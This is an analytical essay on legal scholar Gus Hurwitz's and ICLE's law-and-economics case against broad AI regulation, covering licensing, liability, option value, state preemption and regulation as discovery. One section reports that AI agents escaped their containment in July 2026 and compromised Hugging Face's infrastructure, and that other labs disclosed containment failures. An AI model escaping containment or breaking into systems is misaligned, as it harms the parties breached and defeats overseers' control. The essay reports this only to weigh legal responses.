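# Gus Hurwitz's law-and-economics case against broad AI regulation

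## Who Gus Hurwitz is and how Hurwitz approaches technology law

Justin "Gus" Hurwitz is a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who studies technology regulation. He doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own body of law or its own regulator. When an AI system does harm, he would rely first on existing law on that kind of harm, the courts, and rules that officials can correct as they learn more.

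Hurwitz's reasons for opposing broad AI regulation come mostly from law and economics, which studies legal rules by their effects on incentives, costs and benefits. He developed this approach while working on telecommunications, antitrust and other subjects, well before ChatGPT made AI a political issue, so his career explains much of what he now says about AI.

### From Los Alamos to Penn

Hurwitz came to law from computing. According to the International Center for Law and Economics' biography *Gus Hurwitz*, he held research posts at Los Alamos National Laboratory as an undergraduate and graduate student, and was on a team there that set a speed record for sending data over the Internet2 network. In Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025), an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, he said he turned to law during the fights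 over online copyright of the late 1990s and early 2000s, wanting to be the lawyer who helped engineers do what they wanted to do.

Hurwitz studied law at Chicago, the school most closely associated with law and economics, on scholarships in that field, and also earned a master's in economics from George Mason University. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Gus Hurwitz on Technology and the Law*, that he sees most problems through two kinds of economics. Transaction-cost economics studies what it costs people to find one another, strike a bargain and enforce it. Public choice treats legislators, regulators and lobbyists as people with interests of their own, much like buyers and sellers. A scholar who uses these tools will examine regulators' incentives as readily as companies' incentives.

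From 2007 to 2010, Hurwitz was a trial attorney in the telecommunications and media section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. His preference for narrow cases over sweeping rules may owe something to those years; he still describes antitrust law as a scalpel. He then became the first research fellow at Penn's Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition, and later a professor at the University of Nebraska, where he founded the Governance and Technology Center to bring law students and engineers together. He left Nebraska in 2023 and is now academic director of the Penn center.

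Hurwitz also works in policy. A Penn biography, the SNF Paideia Program's *Justin (Gus) Hurwitz*, lists appearances before committees of both houses of Congress, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, lists past or present ties to the Classical Liberal Institute at New York University and the American Enterprise Institute. He has directed the law and economics programs of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank in Portland, Oregon, since his time at Nebraska.

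### ICLE and its money

Geoffrey Manne founded ICLE in 2009 after working in Microsoft's legal department, according to the NYU Review of Law and Social Change's profile *Geoffrey A. Manne*. The center commissions and publishes research on antitrust, privacy, telecommunications and innovation policy. In 2023 it had 14 employees and more than 70 academic affiliates.

Its legal name is International Policy Network, and the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *International Policy Network* show revenue of $7.37 million in 2024, 96% of it from contributions. Revenue had more than tripled from $2.25 million in 2019. That year is a fairer starting point than 2018, when revenue was $366,000, because Manne became president of the legal entity in the last week of 2018.

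ICLE does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups. InfluenceWatch found three gifts in tax filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, and in 2022 $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The Koch gift was about 12% of ICLE's revenue in 2021, and the other two together were less than 5% of its revenue in 2022. An undated disclosure on Truth on the Market, a blog that several ICLE employees write for, gives a longer list of current and past supporters, without amounts, that includes Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and SpaceX. *Working the Refs*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of the industry, also names Amazon, Facebook and Google.

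Hurwitz also has a direct stake. ICLE paid him $160,000 in 2023 as an outside contractor for "content research", according to tax data in Intellispect's *International Policy Network*. Truth on the Market's bloggers write that none of them has ever changed a view for money, though they concede that this may be because nobody has offered them enough.

Several of these companies build AI and stand to gain from light regulation. That is a good reason to check each step of Hurwitz's arguments and to give less weight to those that rest only on his judgment, but it does not refute the arguments. His training in law and economics came before ICLE existed, and the public record does not show how much any single technology company gave it.

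### How law and economics judges a rule

Suppose a company offers a phone app that analyzes a photograph of a mole and advises the user whether to see a doctor. In a year, 100,000 people use it. The app leads 300 people with early skin cancer to see a doctor when they otherwise wouldn't have, and it wrongly reassures 20 who otherwise would have gone.

Judging a rule about the app by its costs and benefits means counting both groups, adding smaller items such as needless appointments, and comparing the total with what would happen under another rule. A headline about 20 missed cancers gives only part of that total. Hurwitz told Hendrix that he would have the question "what's the denominator?" tattooed on himself. He thinks a terrible event that will never recur should not change policy, while a moderate harm that affects most of the population every day deserves serious thought.

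A regulator can err by banning an app that helps more patients than it harms, or by allowing one that harms more than it helps. Banning this app would spare the 20 but lose the 300. Officials must usually decide before anyone knows the numbers, so a stricter rule lowers the risk of allowing a harmful app but raises the risk of banning a useful one. Patients whom the app misled may complain, sue and talk to reporters, whereas nobody learns that a banned app would have caught their cancer. Law-and-economics scholars often infer from this that regulators tend to ban too much. The inference is plausible but incomplete, because a patient whose cancer the app missed may never connect it with the app either.

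The next choice is whether to prevent harms or respond to them, which *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists among seven factors in the design of AI laws. Precautionary regulation restricts a technology because it might cause harm, before anyone has shown that it does. Under such a rule, the company would have to prove the app safe before selling it, as drug makers do. After-the-fact liability lets the company sell the app and makes it pay those it injures.

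Liability can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay damages will take care in advance. Judge Learned Hand argued in 1947 that a precaution is worth taking when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. For the app, P is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002 per user. If each missed cancer costs the company $1 million in damages, the expected loss is $200 per user, and a fix that halves the errors is worth up to $100 per user. The main attraction of relying on liability is that the company knows more about such fixes than a regulator does. But the threat of a lawsuit loses most of its deterrent effect when patients can't trace the harm to the app, or when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

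The United States has traditionally preferred after-the-fact penalties for technology, according to a news report on the press page of Encode, a campaign group. The report concerns a proposal, opposed by free-market think tanks and some academics, for the government to approve AI models before release.

Hurwitz leans toward the after-the-fact approach, though he does not treat technology as harmless. He conceded to Hendrix that there is plenty of evidence that social media "aren't great for kids". But he disliked the idea of a ban because the same services help many disadvantaged children, and he wanted to know the size of each effect. He called himself a supporter of AI and said that generative AI may be a transformational technology that nobody yet understands. He said society would have to decide what guardrails it wanted before lawyers could do much good by stretching old law to cover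 the new tools. That remark is slightly at odds with his later confidence in existing law, although both are reasons not to hurry.

Courts develop common law one dispute at a time. A court that hears a patient's suit over the mole app learns about one product and one injury, and a later court can treat a different app differently. An agency instead writes a general rule for all such apps. It can act before anyone sues and gather evidence that no single patient could afford, but its mistakes affect every product at once.

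Hurwitz's own example was the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 proposal to ban non-compete agreements, contracts that stop workers from joining a rival. He thought some of these agreements were harmful, some useful and many puzzling, and a broad ban would prohibit them all. It might also provoke Congress or the courts into denying the commission any authority over the subject, even in a narrower case it could have won. But case law depends on litigation, and Hurwitz partly agreed with Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, that antitrust agencies litigate too little and leave lawyers to rely on folk knowledge about what the law means. He and Manne proposed that agencies treat regulation as a discovery process, with rules designed to produce information, out of the same worry about deciding too much too early.

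### Tech Refactored

At Nebraska, Hurwitz tried to spread technical knowledge among lawyers partly through *Tech Refactored*, a podcast from the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center. He hosted it with three co-hosts, and it ran for 118 episodes before ending in May 2023. The subjects ranged from gene editing to train derailments. AI came up several times, including in a January 2023 episode on traffic management and a May 2023 episode on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In the May episode, Hurwitz talked with two Nebraska researchers, Niloofar Mansoor and Mrinal Rawool.

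The fullest record of Hurwitz in conversation about AI in these years is a 2022 episode of Tech Refactored with the writer Brian Christian, on Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the difficulty of making a machine-learning system do what its makers intend. Christian described a résumé filter that Amazon built and then scrapped. Amazon had trained it on the company's past hiring, and it marked down applicants whose résumés contained the word "women's". Hurwitz asked whether such a system might be useful as a test, since it had exposed a bias the company might not have known it had. He also asked whether part of the trouble was using one algorithm for a very large problem.

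Christian took up the second question with the example of bail. When a strict judge and a lenient judge handle similar defendants, researchers can see what happens to the people whom only the lenient judge releases. A single algorithm for every court would eliminate that evidence. This is Christian's argument, and Hurwitz's questions as host are weak evidence of his own beliefs. But in Tech Refactored, Hurwitz did offer one example from his teaching that reflects his broader suspicion of uniform solutions. The federal government long tested cars with dummies modeled on male drivers, and there may be no single design that is safest for both men and women.

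### Lawyers, engineers and who makes technology policy

By 2023 Hurwitz had come to think he was teaching the wrong students. He told Hendrix that society gains more when engineers learn a little about law and politics than when lawyers learn a little about technology, and that he showed audiences a differential equation to make the point. The claim amounts to ∂B/∂L > ∂B/∂T, where B is the benefit to society, L is engineers' knowledge of law and T is lawyers' knowledge of technology. By 2025 he was wearing the equation on a shirt and teaching mostly engineering students.

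One reason for the shift is that a few lessons about how law works are easy to teach engineers and change how they deal with lawyers and officials. Hurwitz says engineers tend to read law as if it were computer code and expect a statute to work as a specification. They do not know that courts may read a statute's words in unexpected ways, or that a provision can stay on the books after a court has held it unconstitutional.

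The other reason is who chooses which school. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hurwitz argued that people interested in technology go to law school because they think technology causes problems and law is the solution, while people who believe in technology build it. The first group then supplies the professors, the advocates and many of the staff who handle safety and policy inside companies, and they start from the view that technology is "first and foremost harmful". Hurwitz would rather they started from its benefits and worked to prevent harm at the margins. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former Federal Trade Commission official, said technologists sort themselves in a similar way. Those who trust markets stay in industry, he said, so the ones who come to Washington are mostly skeptics.

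Hurwitz's remedy is for engineering departments to hire tenured law professors. They would teach engineering students and, through informal conversations with colleagues who design the technology, unlearn some of what they had heard in policy circles. He doubts this will happen, since engineering departments reward bringing in grants and supervising doctoral students, which a lawyer could not do.

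The first reason is easier to accept than the second because it assumes only that beginners gain a lot from learning the basics. Most teachers would grant that, though the same reasoning may apply to lawyers learning engineering. The second reason depends on what one counts as a benefit. Someone who thinks technology companies have escaped regulation for too long could accept the description of who goes to law school and be glad those people go, because somebody has to represent the people whom the companies' products harm.

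AI also fits the pattern badly. Chilson pointed out that many engineers who build AI now turn to law first, and that even some AI companies have called for regulation of their own technology. Hurwitz answered that most engineers who enter policy learn about it from people who already see technology as dangerous, and that for every Chilson there are 10 or perhaps 100 on the other side. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test against engineers' views if those who oppose regulation confirm it and those who favor regulation are said to have had the wrong teachers.

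Hurwitz bases all of this on experience and offers no data for it. His ratio of 10 or 100 to one and his figure of 85% of the benefit for 15% of the work are guesses. Researchers could test the claim about sorting by asking law and engineering students, in their first week and again at graduation, whether they expect particular technologies to do more harm than good. A gap in the first week would support Hurwitz, while one that opened later would point to the teaching. Researchers could test the claim about benefits with an experiment. Where short courses have more applicants than places, a lottery could admit some engineers to a law course and some law students to an engineering course. Examiners who did not know who had taken which course could then grade a later piece of work from everyone who applied, such as a written comment on a proposed rule.

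## Whether AI needs laws and a regulator of its own

Hurwitz begins his case against a special law for AI by comparing AI with earlier inventions. In September 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that there had been no "transistor policy" when Bell Labs was developing the transistor and no "steam engine policy" in James Watt's day, and he asked why AI should be different. His point was that nobody had made a policy for the invention itself, although both inventions were developed under existing law. The Federal Communications Commission regulated AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, and Watt worked under patent law and tort law (the law under which people sue over injuries).

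The steam engine is a weaker example for Hurwitz than it first seems. In 1852, after years of boiler explosions on American steamboats, Congress required boiler inspections and licenses for engineers, which was a fairly strict steam engine policy. Hurwitz could reply that the law came some 80 years after Watt's first patent, when people knew how boilers failed, and that it covered only steamboats. But passengers died while Congress was learning, and whether a similar delay is tolerable for AI depends on how bad the first accidents could be.

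Hurwitz also thinks most state AI laws are redundant. He said, as an offhand guess, that about 90% of them declare that using AI to do something illegal is illegal. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Checking his estimate would require reading all the enacted laws. Some well-known laws clearly do more than prohibit what is already illegal. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and California requires companies to publish documentation about the data they use to train generative AI. ICLE complains about the burden of both, which would be odd if state AI laws added almost nothing, although the other 10% could account for most of the burden.

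Hurwitz is also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for it in 2023, Hurwitz took the request as a boast about the product's power and as an established company asking for rules that would hold back newcomers. He added that cooperation between companies and government is often good, and that AT&T's cooperation had served the country well. He was similarly wary of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made in Washington in July 2023. Baker (2023), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, credits him with calling these "a bag of promises".

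### Who wrote ICLE's filings

Two filings from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), neither signed by Hurwitz, make the case in detail. Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, answered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Geoffrey Manne is one of the six authors. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, answered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked what federal rules hold AI back. They quote Hurwitz and Manne on regulation as a discovery process but state that the views are their own. Hurwitz plainly shares the general outlook, but the specific arguments are ICLE's.

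### One name for many technologies

NTIA defined an AI system as, roughly, any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. Stout and colleagues objected that this could cover virtually all software. They call the mistake regulatory overaggregation, which means putting unlike technologies and harms in one legal category. A language model, an image generator and a film recommender work and fail in different ways. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a "law of cyberspace" by comparing it to a "law of the horse", and ICLE thinks a law of AI would be no more useful.

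Privacy is their example of the mistake. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy as a right to be let alone, much like a property right in one's public identity. That idea only partly captures the harm when someone posts an ex-partner's intimate photographs, and it has little to do with the danger when a phone company's location data reaches a bounty hunter, who may be a stalker. A single privacy law tends to deal badly with both problems. Intellectual property is the more successful example, because Congress wrote separate statutes for copyrights, patents and trademarks, and courts borrowed ideas between them where that helped.

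The comparison is a persuasive argument against a single AI code, but it gives little support to the view that AI needs no new law, since copyright and patents each have their own statute. A legislature that followed it would write several narrow AI laws, perhaps one on hiring software and another on the most powerful models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, much as financial regulators supervise banks and insurers whose products change quickly. Such a rule would not apply to spam filters. ICLE's position could allow it, because ICLE accepts new controls where AI causes a new kind of harm or one that existing law does not cover.

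### Harmful uses and harmful tools

ICLE would rather regulate what people do with AI than AI itself. Stout and colleagues suggest that if cameras were new, one could imagine a long list of harms from them, yet a general accountability regime for cameras would be absurd. The law instead punishes secret filming. Similarly, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 1984 that Sony was not liable for customers who infringed copyright with its Betamax video recorder, because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Copyright owners could still pursue the infringers. ICLE accepts a few exceptions, such as switchblades, which many places ban outright because lawmakers saw almost no lawful use for them.

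ICLE's test compares the likelihood of harmful and harmless uses. By ICLE's own law-and-economics standards, the test should also weigh the size of each harm and benefit. If a million people used a model for homework and one used it to start an epidemic, harmless use would be far more likely, but the model could still do more harm than good. The comparison with cameras has another weakness, which mattered less in 2023. Unlike a camera, an AI agent can take a harmful step that no person chose.

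The same preference explains ICLE's dislike of the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The draft sorted AI systems by risk, banned the riskiest and required formal assessments of the next group. ICLE asked what would happen if police could use public data and a spreadsheet to do 80% of what a banned crime-prediction system does. If the practice is wrong, it is wrong whichever tool the police use. ICLE also thought a ban on facial recognition in public places went too far, because police might use it to find lost children. Another proposal would have required a new assessment whenever a high-risk system learned something its developers had not expected, although unexpected discoveries are one of the main reasons to use machine learning.

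The Act became law in 2024, after many changes. In July 2026 an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay somewhat supports the charge that Europe legislated too early, though governments also delay rules because companies lobby them to.

### Licenses and the cost of compliance

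Altman had suggested to the Senate that a central agency license AI. ICLE replied that AI is more like chemicals than like nuclear power. No single agency licenses every use of chemicals. One regulates workers' exposure, and others deal with adulterated goods. Similarly, the officials who already oversee medical devices will understand a diagnostic program better than a general AI agency would. Licensing would also slow down new products and even fixes to old ones. ICLE conceded that a license might make sense in narrow cases, such as military weapons.

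Two years later, ICLE was much more critical of those specialist agencies. General Motors asked the federal car-safety regulator in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from some of its standards. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment and still had not decided when the company gave up in 2020. ICLE now wants Congress to define "driver" to include automated systems and to create a provisional approval route for medical devices that use AI. The first change would remove the assumption that drivers are human, which is consistent with treating all technologies alike. The second would be a special rule for AI, which ICLE favors because it would let products reach patients sooner.

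ICLE's other objection to a central regulator is that compliance costs can protect large companies. Suppose, as ICLE does, that a rule costs every company $1 million a year. That is 10 cents a unit for a company that sells 10 million units a year, but $10 a unit for a rival that sells 100,000. If small companies have to charge $10 more to survive, the large one can also raise its price by up to $10, taking in up to $100 million more a year because of a rule that costs it $1 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen even if the large company supported the rule in good faith.

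The $100 million is an upper limit, reached only if customers buy just as much at the higher price and no other large company undercuts that price. Several large companies now compete to sell AI. The effect disappears if the rule exempts small companies, as the Carnegie Endowment's proposal does, because the large company then pays its 10 cents while the rival pays nothing. Hurwitz's suspicion is more useful for judging regulators that the industry designs for itself. On a Lawfare podcast, Google's Kent Walker discussed his company's plan for a privately funded body of technical experts to govern the most advanced AI under federal oversight. Much would depend on who paid for it and whether newcomers had a say in its rules.

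### When it pays to wait

In the 2025 filing, Fruits and colleagues also recommend "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing law and collecting evidence before writing rules for AI. They base this on option value, the benefit of delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. Their model is the 2004 law that postponed most federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight.

For example, suppose a rule would cost society $40 million a year in lost benefits. There is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. After a year, everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous. A permanent rule adopted now prevents $50 million of harm a year on average and costs $40 million, so it gains $20 million over two years. If officials wait, society gains nothing in the first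 year, but in the second they adopt the rule only if the technology is dangerous. That gains $60 million half the time, or $30 million on average. Waiting is better, even though the permanent rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The answer changes if officials can repeal the rule, or if harm that starts in the first year can't be stopped later. The table gives the average gain over two years, in millions of dollars, compared with never having a rule.

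| | Permanent rule now | Rule now, repeal if harmless | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later rule can stop the harm | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| A later rule comes too late | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Waiting is better than the permanent rule only in the first row, and worse than the repealable rule in both rows, so ICLE's argument depends on rules being hard to remove. They often are, but Fruits and colleagues recommend that AI rules expire unless officials renew them, and the easier a rule is to remove, the less waiting gains. Their best answer is that people may learn nothing while a rule is in force. The repealable rule would then gain only $20 million, and waiting would be the better choice in the first row. This is a good argument against banning a technology but a poor one against requiring companies to test their models or report accidents, since such duties produce information.

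The second row is closer to the original idea of option value. ICLE cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental preservation. If a developer wants to flood a valley and nobody yet knows what the valley is worth, option value is a reason to leave it alone for now, because the flooding can't be undone. ICLE applies the same reasoning to regulation, treating the rule as the step that is hard to undo. That is legitimate where the rule would be harder to undo than the harm, but not for a harm such as an engineered epidemic, which would be harder to undo than the rule.

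### Harms too large for a lawsuit

ICLE does not want AI companies to escape responsibility. In 2023 it suggested that NTIA study strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, or product liability, under which it pays for harm from defective products. Some people who worry far more about AI would also support liability. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the law professor Gabriel Weil favors liability for frontier AI, the most capable models, partly because the amount a company might owe grows with the risks it takes.

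For the largest harms, though, liability deters too little. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average, far more than it costs. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million on average, and a company that only seeks profit won't buy it. Strict liability doesn't help, because the company still can't lose more than it has. Weil has argued elsewhere for punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, which would make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. That might work if small accidents usually come first and victims can trace them to the company responsible. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registers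 of frontier models and autonomous agents, which would help with the tracing, but creating them would require new law.

ICLE's main answer in 2023 was that catastrophe was not a serious prospect. It rejected regulation based on fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It said existing systems were nowhere near AGI and were "essentially just advanced prediction engines", and it called comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war irresponsible. But it conceded that the position might "need to be revisited as AI technologies progress".

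AI systems have progressed enough that the question is worth revisiting. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents. One can still call these systems prediction engines, but that description is no longer reassuring if they can break into another company's infrastructure.

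The incidents don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, and existing law covers some of the harm. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, though only after the damage was done. But ICLE had written that the law should focus on the criminal's actions rather than the AI, and there was no criminal here. Hacking laws generally require intent. A law written specifically for AI may fit no better. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and applied unchanged to AI models, and the breach could plausibly qualify only as serious harm to property or the environment. The incidents make a good case for a narrow law on how frontier developers contain their agents and report escapes, but they do little to support a general AI code.

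Hurwitz gave his 2025 interview ten months before the breach, so it would be unfair to treat it as his verdict on these events. He said little in it about catastrophe. When Neil Chilson remarked that no earlier technology in his career had a vocal group warning that it would kill humanity, Hurwitz joked that he didn't remember "a Teletubby army". More usefully for this question, he told Frazier and colleagues that big technology laws usually follow a crisis and that legislators often respond poorly. He offered this as a reason to be relaxed about today's scattered debate, but it is also a reason to draft a narrow law before a crisis, while legislators have time to get it right.

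### States, Congress and the White House

In its 2025 filing, ICLE asks Congress to preempt, or displace, state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. ICLE argues that a company can't train a different model for each state, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. A pork producer can raise some pigs to meet California's rules and others for sale elsewhere, but the developer of an openly available model can't control where people use it. In a press release from ICLE (2025), Kristian Stout called inconsistent state rules the greatest immediate threat to gathering evidence about AI.

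Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. According to StateScoop, he said that harm is certain but its form is not, so it would be "reckless" to stop states from adapting. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a reply to the same White House request, the privacy group EPIC rejected the idea that existing laws hinder AI and described them as necessary protection. ICLE's own reasoning partly supports Richards. If nobody yet knows which rules work, trying different ones in different states is a way to find out, and Congress might take years to repeal a preemption law that turned out badly. ICLE has a stronger argument about rules for training, where one state's experiment does bind the others.

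Hurwitz seems torn on state regulation. He told Hendrix in 2023 that an internet with different rules in every state doesn't work, and that Congress could preempt bad state laws. In the same conversation, he regretted that states have become less able to try out different policies.

ICLE's wording also creates a problem for its position that states should keep their tort law. It wants Congress to bar state laws "related to" the design of AI systems, language modeled on a 1978 airline law that the Supreme Court has read broadly. Product liability is mostly state law, and defective design is one of its main claims. Unless Congress explicitly protected such suits, a developer could argue that the federal law preempted them.

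In March 2026, the White House recommended preempting state AI laws, according to DX Today's podcast episode *Federal Preemption and the White House AI Framework* (2026). In June, Executive Order 14409 set up a federal review of frontier models before release. The Federation of American Scientists describes the review as voluntary, says the government has up to 30 days to examine a model, and notes that the order expressly forbids mandatory licensing.

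On paper, this is close to what ICLE asked for, but the government has intervened more than the order suggests. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes how officials used export controls that summer to take Anthropic's frontier model Fable offline, then negotiated its return with the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary program has become in effect a licensing system.

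This result is a problem for people who prefer existing law to a new AI statute. Officials used export control, which is existing law, to hold back a model without going through the courts that Hurwitz trusts to correct mistakes. A short statute specifying when and for how long the government may delay a model, and how the company can appeal, might restrain officials more than having no AI law.

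## How agencies should regulate what they do not yet understand

Even a narrow AI statute would leave officials making decisions about systems that nobody fully understands. *Regulating into Uncertainty*, a 2020 working paper by Hurwitz and Manne, argues that agencies facing such uncertainty should write some rules in order to find out what they don't know, then change the rules as they learn. Hurwitz and Manne call this regulation as a discovery process. The paper deals with platforms and telecommunications, and ICLE later applied the idea to AI.

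### Learning from a rule's mistakes

Hurwitz and Manne begin by asking why Congress, if it knows enough to tell an agency what to do, doesn't write the rules itself. They think the usual answer, that agencies employ experts, is only part of the explanation, because the facts needed to determine the best rule often don't exist yet when the agency has to write one.

Markets deal with this problem through prices and losses. A company that launches a bad product loses money, so its managers find out that something is wrong even if nobody can say what. Prices also reflect knowledge that people can't put into words, such as the skill of a master plumber. An agency learns mostly what people can write down for it. In a later passage that ICLE quotes, Hurwitz and Manne argue that Amazon Prime would have disappeared if customers hadn't wanted it, but a bad rule has the force of law until somebody repeals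 it.

The comparison makes markets look slightly better than they are. A company loses money when it disappoints its customers, but it may lose nothing when it harms other people, which is a main reason for regulating companies at all. Still, Hurwitz and Manne need only show that rules should face some test of whether they work.

Hurwitz and Manne take their model of such a test from the economist Israel Kirzner's writing on traffic signals. Almost any timing of the lights will prevent collisions if drivers know and obey the rules. It is much harder to avoid making drivers wait at an empty crossing, because traffic changes through the day. Kirzner imagined signals that reset themselves each morning using the previous day's traffic. The timing would be poor at first, but each day's delays would help to improve it. Hurwitz and Manne worry that regulators put too much effort into getting a rule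 right at the start and too little into being able to correct it.

Some rules already adjust by formula. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, for example, and that threshold rises with inflation. But a formula only handles changes that lawmakers foresaw. An agency can also use a rule to collect evidence. In October 2000, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) suspended its rules on replies to political editorials and personal attacks for 60 days to see whether broadcasters would cover more controversial subjects without them.

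Hurwitz and Manne's most ambitious version is a rule that starts from a prediction and changes if the prediction fails. Their nearest example is the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Congress suspected that competition was possible in parts of the telephone network but didn't know which, so it let competitors enter in stages and planned to remove the old monopoly rules where they succeeded. Hurwitz and Manne admit that the Act's success is debatable. The FCC's experiment went worse. A week after it began, a federal appeals court ordered the agency to repeal the rules because it had already failed to justify them. The court didn't object to experimenting as such, but courts may not give an agency time to learn.

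For example, suppose an agency required makers of AI hiring software to audit it for bias. The agency would say in advance how much it expected the audits to narrow the gap in rejection rates between groups, and what it would do if the gap stayed the same. Ideally it would start with a random half of the companies, so that it could compare them with the rest. Few agencies do anything like this, and it would be an improvement.

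The method is much less useful for rare disasters. Traffic signals produce thousands of observations a day, and a mistake usually delays a driver by a minute. If a serious AI accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a rule would halve that chance, then the chance of seeing no accident in a two-year trial is about 98% without the rule and 99% with it. The trial would almost certainly reveal nothing about whether the rule works. Officials would have to learn from near misses, such as the escapes of AI agents in July 2026, and would need companies to report them.

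Hurwitz and Manne also acknowledge that if companies know a rule will change when it misses its target, they can try to make it miss. They reply that industry already influences agencies, and that officials who publish their tests of success are easier to hold to account. That is a good reply when officials can measure the results themselves, but AI companies hold most of the data about their own systems. The danger is greater if regulators also become friendlier with the companies, as Hurwitz and Manne suggested in a companion paper. Ricochet, which hosted a podcast about the two papers, describes it as a proposal for regulators and companies to see each other "in less adversarial terms".

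*Pigou's Plumber*, the successor to the 2020 paper, puts more weight on experiments. Among other things, it proposes an executive order telling agencies to treat regulations as natural experiments, comparing what happens with and without a rule when officials did not set up a trial.

### The spaceflight precedent

ICLE's example of discovery in practice is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. By ICLE's account, the law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain consent. The FAA continued to license launches, investigate accidents and protect the general public.

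ICLE credits the law with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations. The law probably helped companies that sell trips to tourists. But reusable rockets mostly carry satellites, so a ban on safety rules for passengers would have made little difference to those launches.

The law is also an awkward precedent for ICLE, which has mostly opposed licensing AI. In 2004, Congress let space tourists accept the risks of flying after reading about them, but kept launch licenses to protect everyone else, who had not agreed to those risks. A hospital whose records are stolen by an AI agent has not agreed to the risk either. The closest equivalent for AI would be to leave informed users alone and license the release of models that could endanger other people.

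Postponed rules may also never be written. In 2025, two years after the date it gives for the end of the ban, ICLE wrote that the FAA "now possesses sufficient flight data" to develop safety standards. The standards still didn't exist 21 years after Congress passed the law. Hurwitz and Manne's own paper describes a similar case, in which Congress gave satellite television companies a special copyright license that was supposed to expire after five years, then renewed it in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014. A deadline makes legislators vote without requiring them to look at the evidence, and an industry that has grown up under one arrangement will lobby to keep it. A law that postponed AI rules would be more credible if it also said what data officials must publish before the deadline and what rule would apply if Congress did nothing.

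### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

An agency can revise its rules only if courts allow it. For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine gave agencies considerable freedom to do so, because courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which is particularly ambiguous. It bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that Congress deliberately left undefined.

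Most antitrust lawyers believed that *Chevron* did not apply to this phrase. In *Chevron and the Limits of Administrative Antitrust* (2014), Hurwitz argued that this was mistaken folk knowledge left over from cases the FTC had lost decades earlier. He thought courts might let the FTC ban almost any conduct that harmed anyone in the same market. He objected to this, titling one section "The FTC Should Not Have This Power", and wanted Congress to limit the phrase to what the main antitrust statutes already prohibited. He was concerned partly because the FTC was testing its authority on fast-changing technology companies.

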